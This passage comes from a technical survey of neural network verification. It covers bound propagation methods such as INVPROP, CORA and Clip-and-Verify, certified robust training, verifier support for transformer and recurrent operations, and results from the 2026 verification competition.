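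Another experiment used a classifier with two inputs and an extra output for unfamiliar data. Kotha and colleagues computed a region containing every input that the classifier treats as familiar, which proves that it flags every input outside the region as unfamiliar.

| Method | Enclosure's volume relative to the true set | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP, input region cut into four | 1.14 | 12 |
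| Mixed-integer programming | 1.47 | 1,562 |

INVPROP with four pieces gave a tighter enclosure than the exact solver because the true set isn't convex. The solver's single convex enclosure had to include the hollows in the set, which the four pieces could partly leave out.

### CORA's shared variables

CORA, the zonotope-based verifier that came sixth in the 2026 competition, can pass an output constraint back to the inputs without working backward through the layers. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use the fact that a zonotope method writes the inputs and the outputs in terms of the same variables. In the example, the zonotope gave

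y = x1 + 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂.

If y is at least 2.5, then even with both error terms at their maximum of 1, x1 must be at least 0.5. Propagating the smaller input set gives y = 1.6·x1 + 0.4 + 0.2e₁ + 0.2e₂, which is at most 2.4, the same bound as before.

CORA repeats this step eight times for each new case. It keeps both the constraint and the bounds it implies, so the refined input set can have slanted sides. All the operations are matrix calculations that a graphics processor can run on many cases at once.

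Koller and colleagues measured the effect of refinement by turning it off. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, refinement cut the average number of cases from 1,611 to 652. CORA settled 185 of the 186 queries either way. With refinement, the longest time fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, even though the slowest round of splitting took two and a half times as long. On the competition's small sentence classifiers, refinement cut the average number of cases from 4,402 to 1,529 and raised the share of problems settled from 80.8% to 89.2%.

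The shared variables also help to find counterexamples. CORA picks the values that push the output furthest into the forbidden set, computes the corresponding input and runs the real network on it. Within 50 rounds, this method refuted 647 of the sentence-classifier properties, compared with 257 for an attack that takes a single gradient step.

### Clip-and-Verify

When a verifier bounds a box and fails to prove the property, it normally splits the box and discards the linear bound. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) keeps the bound and uses it to cut off the part of the box where the bound already proves the property. α,β-CROWN now includes this method, which has two versions.

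Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. For a single linear constraint, a short formula gives the new limit on each input by setting all the other inputs to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. Thrun's backward phase reaches the same limits by solving linear programs. After clipping, the verifier evaluates its stored linear functions for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. On a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this can take 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to propagate the bounds again.

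Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge of the constraint and bounds selected hidden neurons directly. For one constraint, this is the γ calculation above with the linear functions already fixed. The bound is then piecewise linear in γ, with a breakpoint wherever an input's coefficient changes sign. Sorting the breakpoints gives the best γ exactly, without gradient steps. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

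The next table compares α,β-CROWN with and without clipping. In the relaxed version shown, the verifier splits each box and then clips the two halves separately. In the Lyapunov benchmark, the verifier tries to prove that a neural controller is stable by showing that a quantity called the Lyapunov function falls at every step.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
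| Lyapunov | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

On the Lyapunov benchmark, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases but cut the running time by only 27%, because each remaining case took about 20 times as long. On the networks for computer systems, it halved the number of cases but made the verifier much slower. Clipping let the verifier prove one more ACAS Xu property and no more properties on the other two benchmarks.

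The benefit was clearer on harder stability problems, where α,β-CROWN without clipping timed out after three days. For one quadrotor controller, relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22. For a version with a larger region to verify, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

Clipping can also use the conditions that come from splitting neurons. On the CIFAR-100 image benchmark, these conditions, not the output constraint, raised the number of properties proved by BICCOS, the cutting-plane method, from 121 to 131.

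### Compared with Thrun's linear programs

None of these three papers cites Thrun, although all three methods assume a violation and propagate its consequences to the inputs, as his did. They differ from his method in what they approximate. His method handles each activation function exactly but treats each layer of weights separately. The newer methods approximate each unstable neuron's activation function with lines, but their bounds relate the output directly to the inputs.

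On the example network, this connection saves many rounds. The table shows how many rounds each method needs to refute the assumption that y is at least t. In each round, the linear method bounds y once and then shrinks the box.

| Assumption | Thrun's method | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| y ≥ 2.01 | 100 | 8 |
| y ≥ 2.001 | 1,000 | 11 |

Thrun's limits move by the same small amount in every round. With linear bounds, the lower limit on x1 moves about half of the remaining distance to 1 in each round, so even a very small margin takes few rounds. For y ≥ 1.8, Thrun's method rules out none of the square, while linear bounds narrow x1 to between 0.78 and 1. The true lower limit on x1 is 0.8.

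Thrun's exact treatment of the activation function can also be an advantage. If x lies between −1 and 1 and ReLU(x) must be at least 0.5, his method finds x ≥ 0.5 in the first round. The linear upper bound, (x + 1)/2, gives only x ≥ 0 in that round and needs a second to reach x ≥ 0.5.

The newer methods also take much less computation per round. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues compared complete clipping with a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten steps. The solver took 2.47 seconds per round and complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy. DeepSRGR, a verifier from 2021, used output constraints in linear programs. Kotha and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN on 200 robustness properties of four networks that classify digits. DeepSRGR proved 133 properties, and its average time per property ranged from 13 minutes to two and a half hours across the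 networks. α,β-CROWN proved 149 without INVPROP and 154 with it, and averaged under nine seconds per property on every network. However, DeepSRGR proved one more property than α,β-CROWN with INVPROP on one of the networks, 31 compared with 30.

Repeatedly tightening the bounds in every hidden layer still takes a lot of computation in deep networks. For an object detector with 167,000 neurons, Kotha and colleagues applied the output constraint only to the last two hidden layers. Of the 116 properties that α,β-CROWN couldn't prove immediately, it proved 48 within five minutes each, and INVPROP added six more.

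Like Thrun's method, the newer methods can stop making progress before they prove a true property. With the extra neuron h3 = ReLU(−2·x1), the linear upper bound on the output is 3 everywhere in the square. Assuming the output is at least 2.5 then excludes no inputs, so further rounds change nothing, and the verifier has to split the square.

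## Training networks so that their bounds are tight

The methods described so far are meant to tighten the bounds on a network's output without changing its weights. Certified training changes the weights so that even simple bounds become tight enough to prove robustness. Networks trained this way are much easier to verify, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images.

### Why most networks are hard to certify

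Most robustness properties are false for an ordinarily trained network, so there is little to certify. Gowal and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained digit classifier by changing each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it misclassified 99.57% of the test images. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 caused errors on every test image.

Training against attacks, which replaces each training image with the altered version an attack finds, makes many more of the properties true but doesn't make them easy to prove. A digit classifier that Gowal and colleagues trained this way still got 96.27% of test images right under attacks of size 0.3, but their exact solver could not verify a meaningful share of them in the time allowed.

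Much of the difficulty of verifying a network comes from unstable neurons. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) used interval bounds to count these neurons in CIFAR-10 classifiers for input changes of up to 2/255. On average, 65.5% of neurons were unstable in a network trained against attacks, compared with 1.18% in one trained with interval bounds. Tighter bounds would lower these figures.

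### Putting the worst case into the loss

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on an image. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins. If mⱼ is the margin of the correct class over rival class j, then

loss = ln(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)).

To train a robust classifier, we would like to reduce the largest loss anywhere in the box around the image, but computing that loss exactly is as hard as verification. An attack finds the loss at one input in the box, so it can underestimate the largest loss but not overestimate it. Replacing each margin with a sound lower bound gives an upper bound on the largest loss, because the loss falls as the margins grow.

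Suppose there are two classes and the margin is 2 on the unaltered image. An attack lowers the margin to 0.5, and interval arithmetic proves only that it stays at or above −1. The cross-entropy losses at these three margins are 0.13, 0.47 and 1.31, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.47 and 1.31. Training against attacks lowers the 0.47, and certified training lowers the 1.31.

Gowal and colleagues used a weighted sum:

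κ × (loss on the unaltered image) + (1 − κ) × (loss from interval bounds at radius ε).

Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. Then κ gradually falls to 1/2 while ε rises to the chosen radius. Interval bounds are extremely wide in an untrained network, and Gowal and colleagues found that training needed the slow increase in ε. The final training radius can exceed the test radius. Their best digit classifier for changes of 0.3 came from training at 0.4.

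One pass through the training digits took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for training against attacks and two minutes for a method based on linear bounds. In 2018 it set records for certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. Certified accuracy rose from 80.68% to 91.95% for digits with perturbations of up to 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% for CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the linear-bound method was still better, with 53.89% against 50.02%.

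On the digit classifier, training had tightened the bounds enough for interval arithmetic alone to certify 91.79% of the images, almost as many as the exact solver. But Lyu and colleagues observed that most neurons go dead during interval training, which could limit what the network can represent.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Tighter bounds prove more about a given network, but training with them usually doesn't produce a better one. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) trained the same digit classifier with five kinds of bound and certified each resulting network with the kind used to train it. The tightness score summarises how many images each kind of bound certifies on an ordinarily trained network as the radius grows.

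| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy at 0.3 | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Symbolic intervals | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

The second row is the most informative because symbolic intervals are provably tighter than interval arithmetic, so they certify every image that interval arithmetic does on the same network. A perfect optimiser could therefore never do worse with them. The worse result must come from how gradient descent searches for the weights, and Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of the bounds that make this search harder.

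One problem is discontinuity, where a tiny change in a weight makes the bound jump. For example, in the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, x is between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w. The pre-activation runs from w − 1 to w + 1. If w is slightly below zero, CROWN's area rule gives the lower line slope 0, and the lower bound on y is 1, which is exact. If w is slightly above zero, the rule switches to slope 1, and the lower bound drops to w, which is almost 0. The gradient there points towards larger w, away from the better bound that w would give just below zero. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 in both cases.

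The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If we shift the first layer's weights steadily in one direction, interval bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ use upper lines with slope u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on the weights, and every further layer compounds these ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. The degree is 1 for interval arithmetic, while for CROWN on a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, Jovanović and colleagues' formula gives a worst-case degree of 18 million. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

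Interval arithmetic came first in five of six combinations of dataset and network. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP beat it by 41.1% to 40.4%. The pattern also held with different starting weights, learning rates and optimisers. No repaired version of the tighter bounds beat interval arithmetic, and most repairs fixed one fault but introduced another. For example, always using slope 1 in CROWN and extending that line to neurons that are always off removes the jumps but makes the bounds much looser.

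Jovanović and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of how jumps in the bounds affect certified accuracy. Before each ReLU layer, they widened the intervals by an amount that repeatedly rose to a maximum and then jumped back down. With a maximum of 1, certified accuracy was 81.8% with the fewest jumps and 57.0% with a thousand times as many. However, their formula also makes the bounds steeper between jumps, so the jumps may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

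The two properties explain why tighter bounds do worse than intervals better than they explain how the methods with tighter bounds rank among themselves. CROWN-IBP has both faults and DeepZ has only one, yet CROWN-IBP did better than DeepZ in all six combinations.

Linear bounds can still help early in training. The full CROWN-IBP method starts with linear bounds on the margins and gradually switches to intervals, and Jovanović and colleagues note that it often beats interval training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports that using linear bounds for the whole network can make training up to hundreds of times slower.

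### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Interval training minimizes an estimate of the worst-case loss that is far above the true value, so it restricts the network more than robustness requires. Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, reduces this overestimate by bounding only a small part of the input box. It runs an attack, draws a small box around the point the attack finds, shifts that box just far enough to fit inside the original one, and propagates intervals from the small box through the network.

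For example, suppose the radius is 2/255 and the small box is a twentieth as wide as the full box. If the attack raises a pixel by the full 2/255, the small box covers only increases between 1.8/255 and 2/255. Intervals that start this narrow stay much tighter. Müller and colleagues found that most affine layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100, but with a small box, more of the neurons that are off stay off for every input in the box and pass on no width.

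The loss from the small box is no longer a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss, since the worst input may lie elsewhere in the original box. The final certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the full box after training, but that verifier has to be stronger. As Müller and colleagues shrank the training box, interval arithmetic soon certified far fewer images, while a verifier that splits neurons into cases at first certified more. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 3.67% of the neurons in the SABR-trained network were unstable, about three times as many as with interval training but still few enough for case splitting.

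A simpler method gives similar results. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed MTL-IBP, which adds two losses:

(1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

In the two-class example, α = 0.01 gives a loss of 0.48 and α = 0.5 gives 0.89. De Palma and colleagues got the best compromises with α between 0.001 and 0.01 for changes of 2/255, and around 0.5 for changes of 8/255, where case splitting is less effective. The exact form of the mixture mattered little, since mixing the margins instead of the losses worked about as well, as did SABR after careful tuning.

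They also tested whether the best training loss is the one closest to the true worst case, which they estimated by running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. At 2/255, the best networks came from a loss that was too high, and at 8/255 from one below the estimate. Only the 2/255 result is conclusive, because the estimate can itself be too high.

The next table shows standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured on unaltered images, followed by certified accuracy. The 2021 figures come from Shi and colleagues, who improved the starting weights for interval training. SortNet is an architecture that limits how fast the output can change.

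| Method | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval training, 2018 | 70.16%, 50.02% | 49.49%, 32.04% |
| Interval training, 2021 | 66.84%, 52.85% | 48.94%, 34.97% |
| SABR, 2022 | 79.24%, 62.84% | 52.38%, 35.13% |
| MTL-IBP, 2023 | 80.11%, 63.24% | 53.35%, 35.44% |
| SortNet, 2022 | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% |

The MTL-IBP figures may be slightly too high, because De Palma and colleagues tuned on the same images they used for the final evaluation, as is usual in the field.

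### Accuracy in 2026

Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report each network's accuracy and the number of test images, out of 10,000, on which α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit. CNN-7 is a standard seven-layer design. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of photographs, and CIFAR-10 has ten.

| Dataset and largest change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
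|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

These are the 2,994 timeouts in 60,000 checks mentioned earlier, and Kaulen concludes that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training. This is true mainly at 2/255. If all the unsettled images there were robust, certified accuracy would be 72.62% for the standard network and 74.61% for the wide one, so we can't tell which is more robust. At 8/255, settling every timeout would add at most 1.34 percentage points to the standard network's certified accuracy. Most of the gap between its standard and certified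 accuracy comes from images with real counterexamples, which no verifier can correctly certify.

Certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen only slightly for this family of methods, from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.49% in 2026, and remains below SortNet's 40.39%. Standard accuracy has improved more, from 48.94% to 57.19%.

Even so, the 8/255 network misclassifies 43% of unaltered images. The most robust classifier in Bunzel's survey correctly classifies about 75% of images under attack at the same radius, though this robustness has not been proven. Differences in network size and training data probably explain part of the gap.

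Whether certification is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often someone attacks the classifier. Gowal and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier from 2018 gets 83.34% of unaltered images right and, at 8/255, none under attack. If an attacker alters a share p of the images, it classifies 0.8334(1 − p) of all images correctly. The certified CNN-7 classifies at least 0.5719(1 − p) + 0.3549p correctly. This guaranteed share is higher than the ordinary classifier's only if p is more than about 42%, and a more accurate ordinary classifier would raise that threshold. At 2/255 the loss is much smaller, since the certified CNN-7 does as well on unaltered images as the 2018 classifier.

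Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the loss of accuracy through distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher has the same design as the student but is trained only against attacks, so it is more accurate and harder to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a penalty for differences between the two networks' last hidden layers. He reports significantly better combinations of standard and certified accuracy, and much higher certified robustness in the students than in their teachers.

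Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare the networks' outputs instead. Their method, AD-CERT, keeps the interval term of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack term with one that trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities as the teacher gives the unaltered one. If the teacher gives an ambiguous image of a cat a 70% chance of being a cat, this distillation term trains the student towards 70%, whereas the usual attack loss would keep pushing it towards 100%. In a direct comparison, matching outputs gave up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching hidden layers, and Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy so far for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

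## Which kinds of network can be verified

Most of the networks so far have consisted of affine layers and ReLUs. Many networks in use today also contain products, divisions and loops, and a verifier can handle such an operation only if someone has worked out a rule for propagating bounds through it.

### What each method requires

Thrun's method needs monotonic activation functions because its backward phase must convert an interval on a neuron's output into a single interval on its pre-activation. For example, if |z| must lie between 0.5 and 1, then z can lie either between -1 and -0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, and linear constraints can't express that choice. GELU, an activation function used in many language models, falls below zero before it rises, so Thrun's method as published doesn't cover it.

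Interval arithmetic works with any operation whose output we can bound from bounds on its inputs, including functions that both rise and fall. For example, the sine of a number between 0 and π lies between 0 and 1, although it is 0 at both ends of that range.

Linear methods need a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound for each operation. Li and colleagues list the operations for which α,β-CROWN has such bounds, including division, sines, GELU and softmax. A constant counts as a linear function, so any operation with an interval rule also has linear bounds, though they may be very loose. The same rules can bound a network's derivatives, because the chain rule is a sequence of sums and products.

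Classical complete methods, which split neurons into cases until no relaxation is needed, require piecewise-linear functions. For example, Kaulen and colleagues describe PyRAT as sound in general but complete only for ReLU networks.

A verifier combines these rules one operation at a time, so a single unsupported operation can stop it. In the 2026 competition, Bright accepted only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, and Agate couldn't handle operations whose output shape depends on the input. Albarghouthi calls it annoying that each new kind of enclosing set or property may need its own operations. Coverage is growing, though. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of NNV also handles graph networks, video classifiers and changes to a network's weights.

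### Smooth curves, maxima and jumps

The sigmoid and the similar function tanh suit all of these methods except the classical complete ones, because splitting never makes them exactly affine.

GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits general nonlinear functions, relaxes the requirement that a network be piecewise linear. It cuts the range of an operation's input and draws new bounding lines for each part, whereas splitting a ReLU means fixing it as on or off. For z² with z between −1 and 1, the closest parallel bounding lines are the constants 0 and 1, which are 1 apart. After a cut at zero, the right half of the curve lies between z − 1/4 and z, a gap of 1/4, and the left half is its mirror image. Cutting each half at its midpoint reduces the gap to 1/16.

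For any smooth curve, halving the range reduces the gap to about a quarter. The gap never reaches zero, so the search may not end if a property holds with no margin. If there is some margin, enough cuts bring the error below it. The verifier also has to choose where to cut, because a smooth curve has no natural cutting point like ReLU's at zero.

Max pooling, common in image classifiers, outputs the largest of a small group of values. Its interval rule, which takes the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit in the group, is exact. Max pooling is also piecewise linear, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), so complete methods can handle it. A group of four values takes three ReLUs, and each can be unstable. If one value is certain to be the largest, the maximum equals that value and needs no relaxation.

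The sign function, which outputs 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, is monotonic and has two constant pieces, but it jumps at zero. The upper and lower bounding lines must be at least 2 apart there, however narrow the input range around zero. The 2026 competition included three traffic-sign classifiers that use this function, with 45 robustness properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of the properties, and no tool proved any.

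### Recurrence

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each step to the next. Most verifiers unroll such a network, copying it once for every step to remove the loop. The computation grows with the length of the sequence, and the proof covers only that length.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied when interval arithmetic can cover sequences of any length. Interval arithmetic can update the limits on the state after each item, so it needs no unrolling, but the limits may grow without end. In one example, each step turns a state of two numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 0.85 of its length and adds x/2 to both numbers, where the input x lies between −ε and ε. The true state stays within about 4.7ε of zero. But interval arithmetic must enclose the turned square in a box √2 times as wide, and 0.85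 × √2 = 1.2, so the previous box grows by 20% at every step. After 50 steps the interval limits are about ±22,700ε.

A disc would avoid this because it keeps its shape when rotated. Xie and Alanwar prove that for layers of this type, with fixed rotations and one real input per pair of numbers, discs loosen the bounds by at most a factor of π/2, however long the sequence.

Other recurrent layers update each number in the state separately:

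new state = a × (old state) + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1. Mamba, a design for language models that keeps a state of fixed size, works this way. If a is 0.9 and u lies between −ε and ε, the interval limits settle at ±ε/(1 − 0.9), or ±10ε, which is exact. In general a and u both depend on the input, and interval arithmetic may bound them loosely, but Xie and Alanwar prove that the recurrence itself adds no further error to a single layer.

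LSTMs and GRUs, two older designs, can be much worse. Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM in which small input changes have only small effects, yet the interval limits on its state spread to a width of at least 0.94 for every ε above zero. In their trained models of these two kinds, the interval limits became useless after a few dozen tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

### Products in transformers

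Transformers, the design behind most language models, turn each token into a vector. In a step called attention, the network derives a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It multiplies each token's query by every token's key to get scores, which determine the attention weight each token gets. It then multiplies the values by these weights and adds up the results. Both multiplications combine two quantities that depend on the input, whereas an affine layer multiplies the input by fixed weights.

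Suppose x lies between l₁ and u₁, and y between l₂ and u₂. The differences x − l₁, u₁ − x, y − l₂ and u₂ − y are never negative, so the product of any two of them is never negative either. Multiplying out four of these products gives two lower and two upper bounds on xy:

(x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂,

(u₁ − x)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≥ u₂x + u₁y − u₁u₂,

(x − l₁)(u₂ − y) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ u₂x + l₁y − l₁u₂,

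(u₁ − x)(y − l₂) ≥ 0, so xy ≤ l₂x + u₁y − u₁l₂.

Li and colleagues give these bounds, called McCormick envelopes, for α,β-CROWN. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and the same is true of the upper bounds, so a verifier can tune the weights just as it tunes the slopes of the lines that bound a ReLU.

The derivation also shows that the first bound is too low by exactly (x − l₁)(y − l₂). This error is zero when either variable is at its lower limit and largest when both are at their upper limits, where it equals the product of the widths of the two ranges. Halving both widths therefore cuts the largest error to a quarter.

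We can see the effect by changing the last step of the small example network from a sum to a product, y = h1·h2. When both neurons are on, y = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2², so the true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2 × 2 = 4. Since both neurons lie between 0 and 2, the two upper bounds on the product are 2·h1 and 2·h2. Either bound alone can reach 4, but their average is h1 + h2, which the ReLU lines limit to 3. At the input (1, 0), the product is 1. Replacing it with h1 + h2 raises the value to 2, and the ReLU lines raise it to 3.

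The bounds also don't account for any relationship between the two factors, and the entries of queries and keys are often related because they come from the same text. Back-substitution can recover some of this relationship. Suppose x and y are the same number, between −1 and 1. The last upper bound becomes −x + y + 1, which equals 1 because the variables cancel. But the two lower bounds become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, and no weighted average of them gives a lower limit above −1, even though the product is never negative.

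The number of products grows with the square of the number of tokens. Each attention head, a separate copy of the calculation, computes a score for every pair of tokens, and each score is a sum of products. The vision transformers in the competition divide an image into 4 or 16 patches and treat each patch as a token, which makes 16 or 256 scores per head. A text of 1,000 tokens makes a million scores per head, or about half that if tokens can only attend to earlier ones.

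### Softmax and normalisation

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Token i, with score sᵢ, gets the weight e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all tokens j.

The tightness of the bounds depends on how this formula is written. With two scores that each lie between 0 and 1, bounding the numerator and denominator separately puts the first weight between 0.18 and 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1. Dividing both by e^(s₁) first gives the weight as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). Each score appears only once in this form, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range, 0.27 to 0.73.

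Even exact ranges for the individual weights leave out the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If both tokens have the value 10, the weighted sum is always 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 5.4 to 14.6.

In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) write that ordinary zonotopes can't represent softmax precisely. They use zonotopes with added linear constraints and binary variables. Earlier methods of this kind relied on mixed-integer programming, which took exponential time, so Winninger, Urban and Wei instead use Lagrangian duality, which replaces constraints with multipliers.

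*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes all the weights in terms of the same variables, so subtracting one weight from another accounts for how they are related. PyRAT already supported softmax with zonotopes, which the paper overlooks when it says that the literature had no sound treatment of softmax for whole sets of inputs.

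Layer normalisation, another standard part of a transformer, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation depend on the current input, so this step includes squares, a square root and a division. Suppose a vector has two entries, the first between 2 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1. The first entry minus the mean and the standard deviation both equal half the difference between the entries, so the first normalised entry is always 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each quantity, 0.5 to 1.5, and so bounds their ratio between 1/3 and 3. If the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, the upper bound on the ratio can be very large.

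Batch normalisation avoids the difficulty because its means and standard deviations stay fixed after training, which makes it an affine map. Partly for this reason, the competition's vision transformers use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation, so the results don't show how well the tools would work on the standard design.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

A network's parameters are its weights and biases. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 benchmarks, from Ladner and colleagues.

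| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| Networks for computer systems | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
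| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet verifiers left the most properties unsettled on them. They have only two or three layers, with three attention heads each, and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

The size of the input region explains some of the other results. Some of the VGG16 properties let only one pixel change, which leaves many neurons in the early layers unaffected. The image generators produce a picture of a vehicle from a chosen distance and four random numbers, and a second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance. Since only five numbers vary, a verifier can split their ranges many times. The lattice networks have two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

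The proportions solved aren't a fair ranking of difficulty, though. Tools had an average of 20 minutes for each VGG16 property and 100 seconds for each vision-transformer property. The transformer benchmark also excluded images that a basic linear method could easily verify, so the 123 proofs out of 200 understate how many true properties α,β-CROWN could prove on an unfiltered set.

A very small network can still be hard to verify. One benchmark concerns the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor, and Ladner and colleagues list its network as having 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 properties of it, and no other tool proved any. PyRAT refuted eight, which shows that it could load the problems.

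Networks with more parameters need more memory. At four bytes each, VGG16's weights take about 0.55 gigabytes, which fits easily on the competition's 24-gigabyte graphics processors. Seven billion parameters would take 28 gigabytes before the verifier stored any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard implementations keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one processor. They adapted auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN to spread these across several processors, using techniques developed for training large models. This allows larger networks to fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

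### Language models

To verify a property of a language model, we have to describe a set of texts as a region of numbers. The set can be, for example, all the texts we get by replacing words in an original text with synonyms. The network represents each word as a vector, called its embedding. For each position in the text, we draw the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the original word and all its permitted synonyms.

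Xie and Alanwar allow up to eight substitutes per word. If 20 words each have eight, there are 9^20 possible texts, more than 10^19, and one set of boxes covers them all. The boxes also contain vectors that correspond to no word, so a property can fail on the boxes even if it holds for every real substitution. Xie and Alanwar can also shrink the boxes towards the original words. This makes proofs easier, but a shrunken box generally excludes the substitutes, and the proof then doesn't cover them. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) treats synonym substitution as a threat to fairness as well as to robustness, and proposes formal fairness certificates.

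The competition's sentence benchmark, safeNLP, contains two classifiers that take a language model's output as input. One detects users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. The designers made variants of each sentence by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then turned the sentences into vectors with a model called Sentence-BERT and computed the smallest box containing the vectors for each sentence and its variants. The verifier receives this 30-dimensional box and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons, so it does not verify Sentence-BERT itself.

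α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 of these properties, with 20 seconds allowed for each, and found that 61% are false. A counterexample here is a vector in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof guarantees the right answer for all the variants that the designers generated, but they could have checked those by running the classifier on each. What the proof adds is the rest of the box, which may include the vectors of other rephrasings. A rephrasing whose vector falls outside the box has no guarantee.

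Some researchers verify the language model itself. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does so with CORA's zonotopes, which are sound but incomplete at that scale. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings about a network's inner workings from single inputs to bounded neighbourhoods around them. The developers of NeuralSAT are working on large GPT models, which are transformers that generate text, using ZonoGPT, a method that Ladner and colleagues cite.

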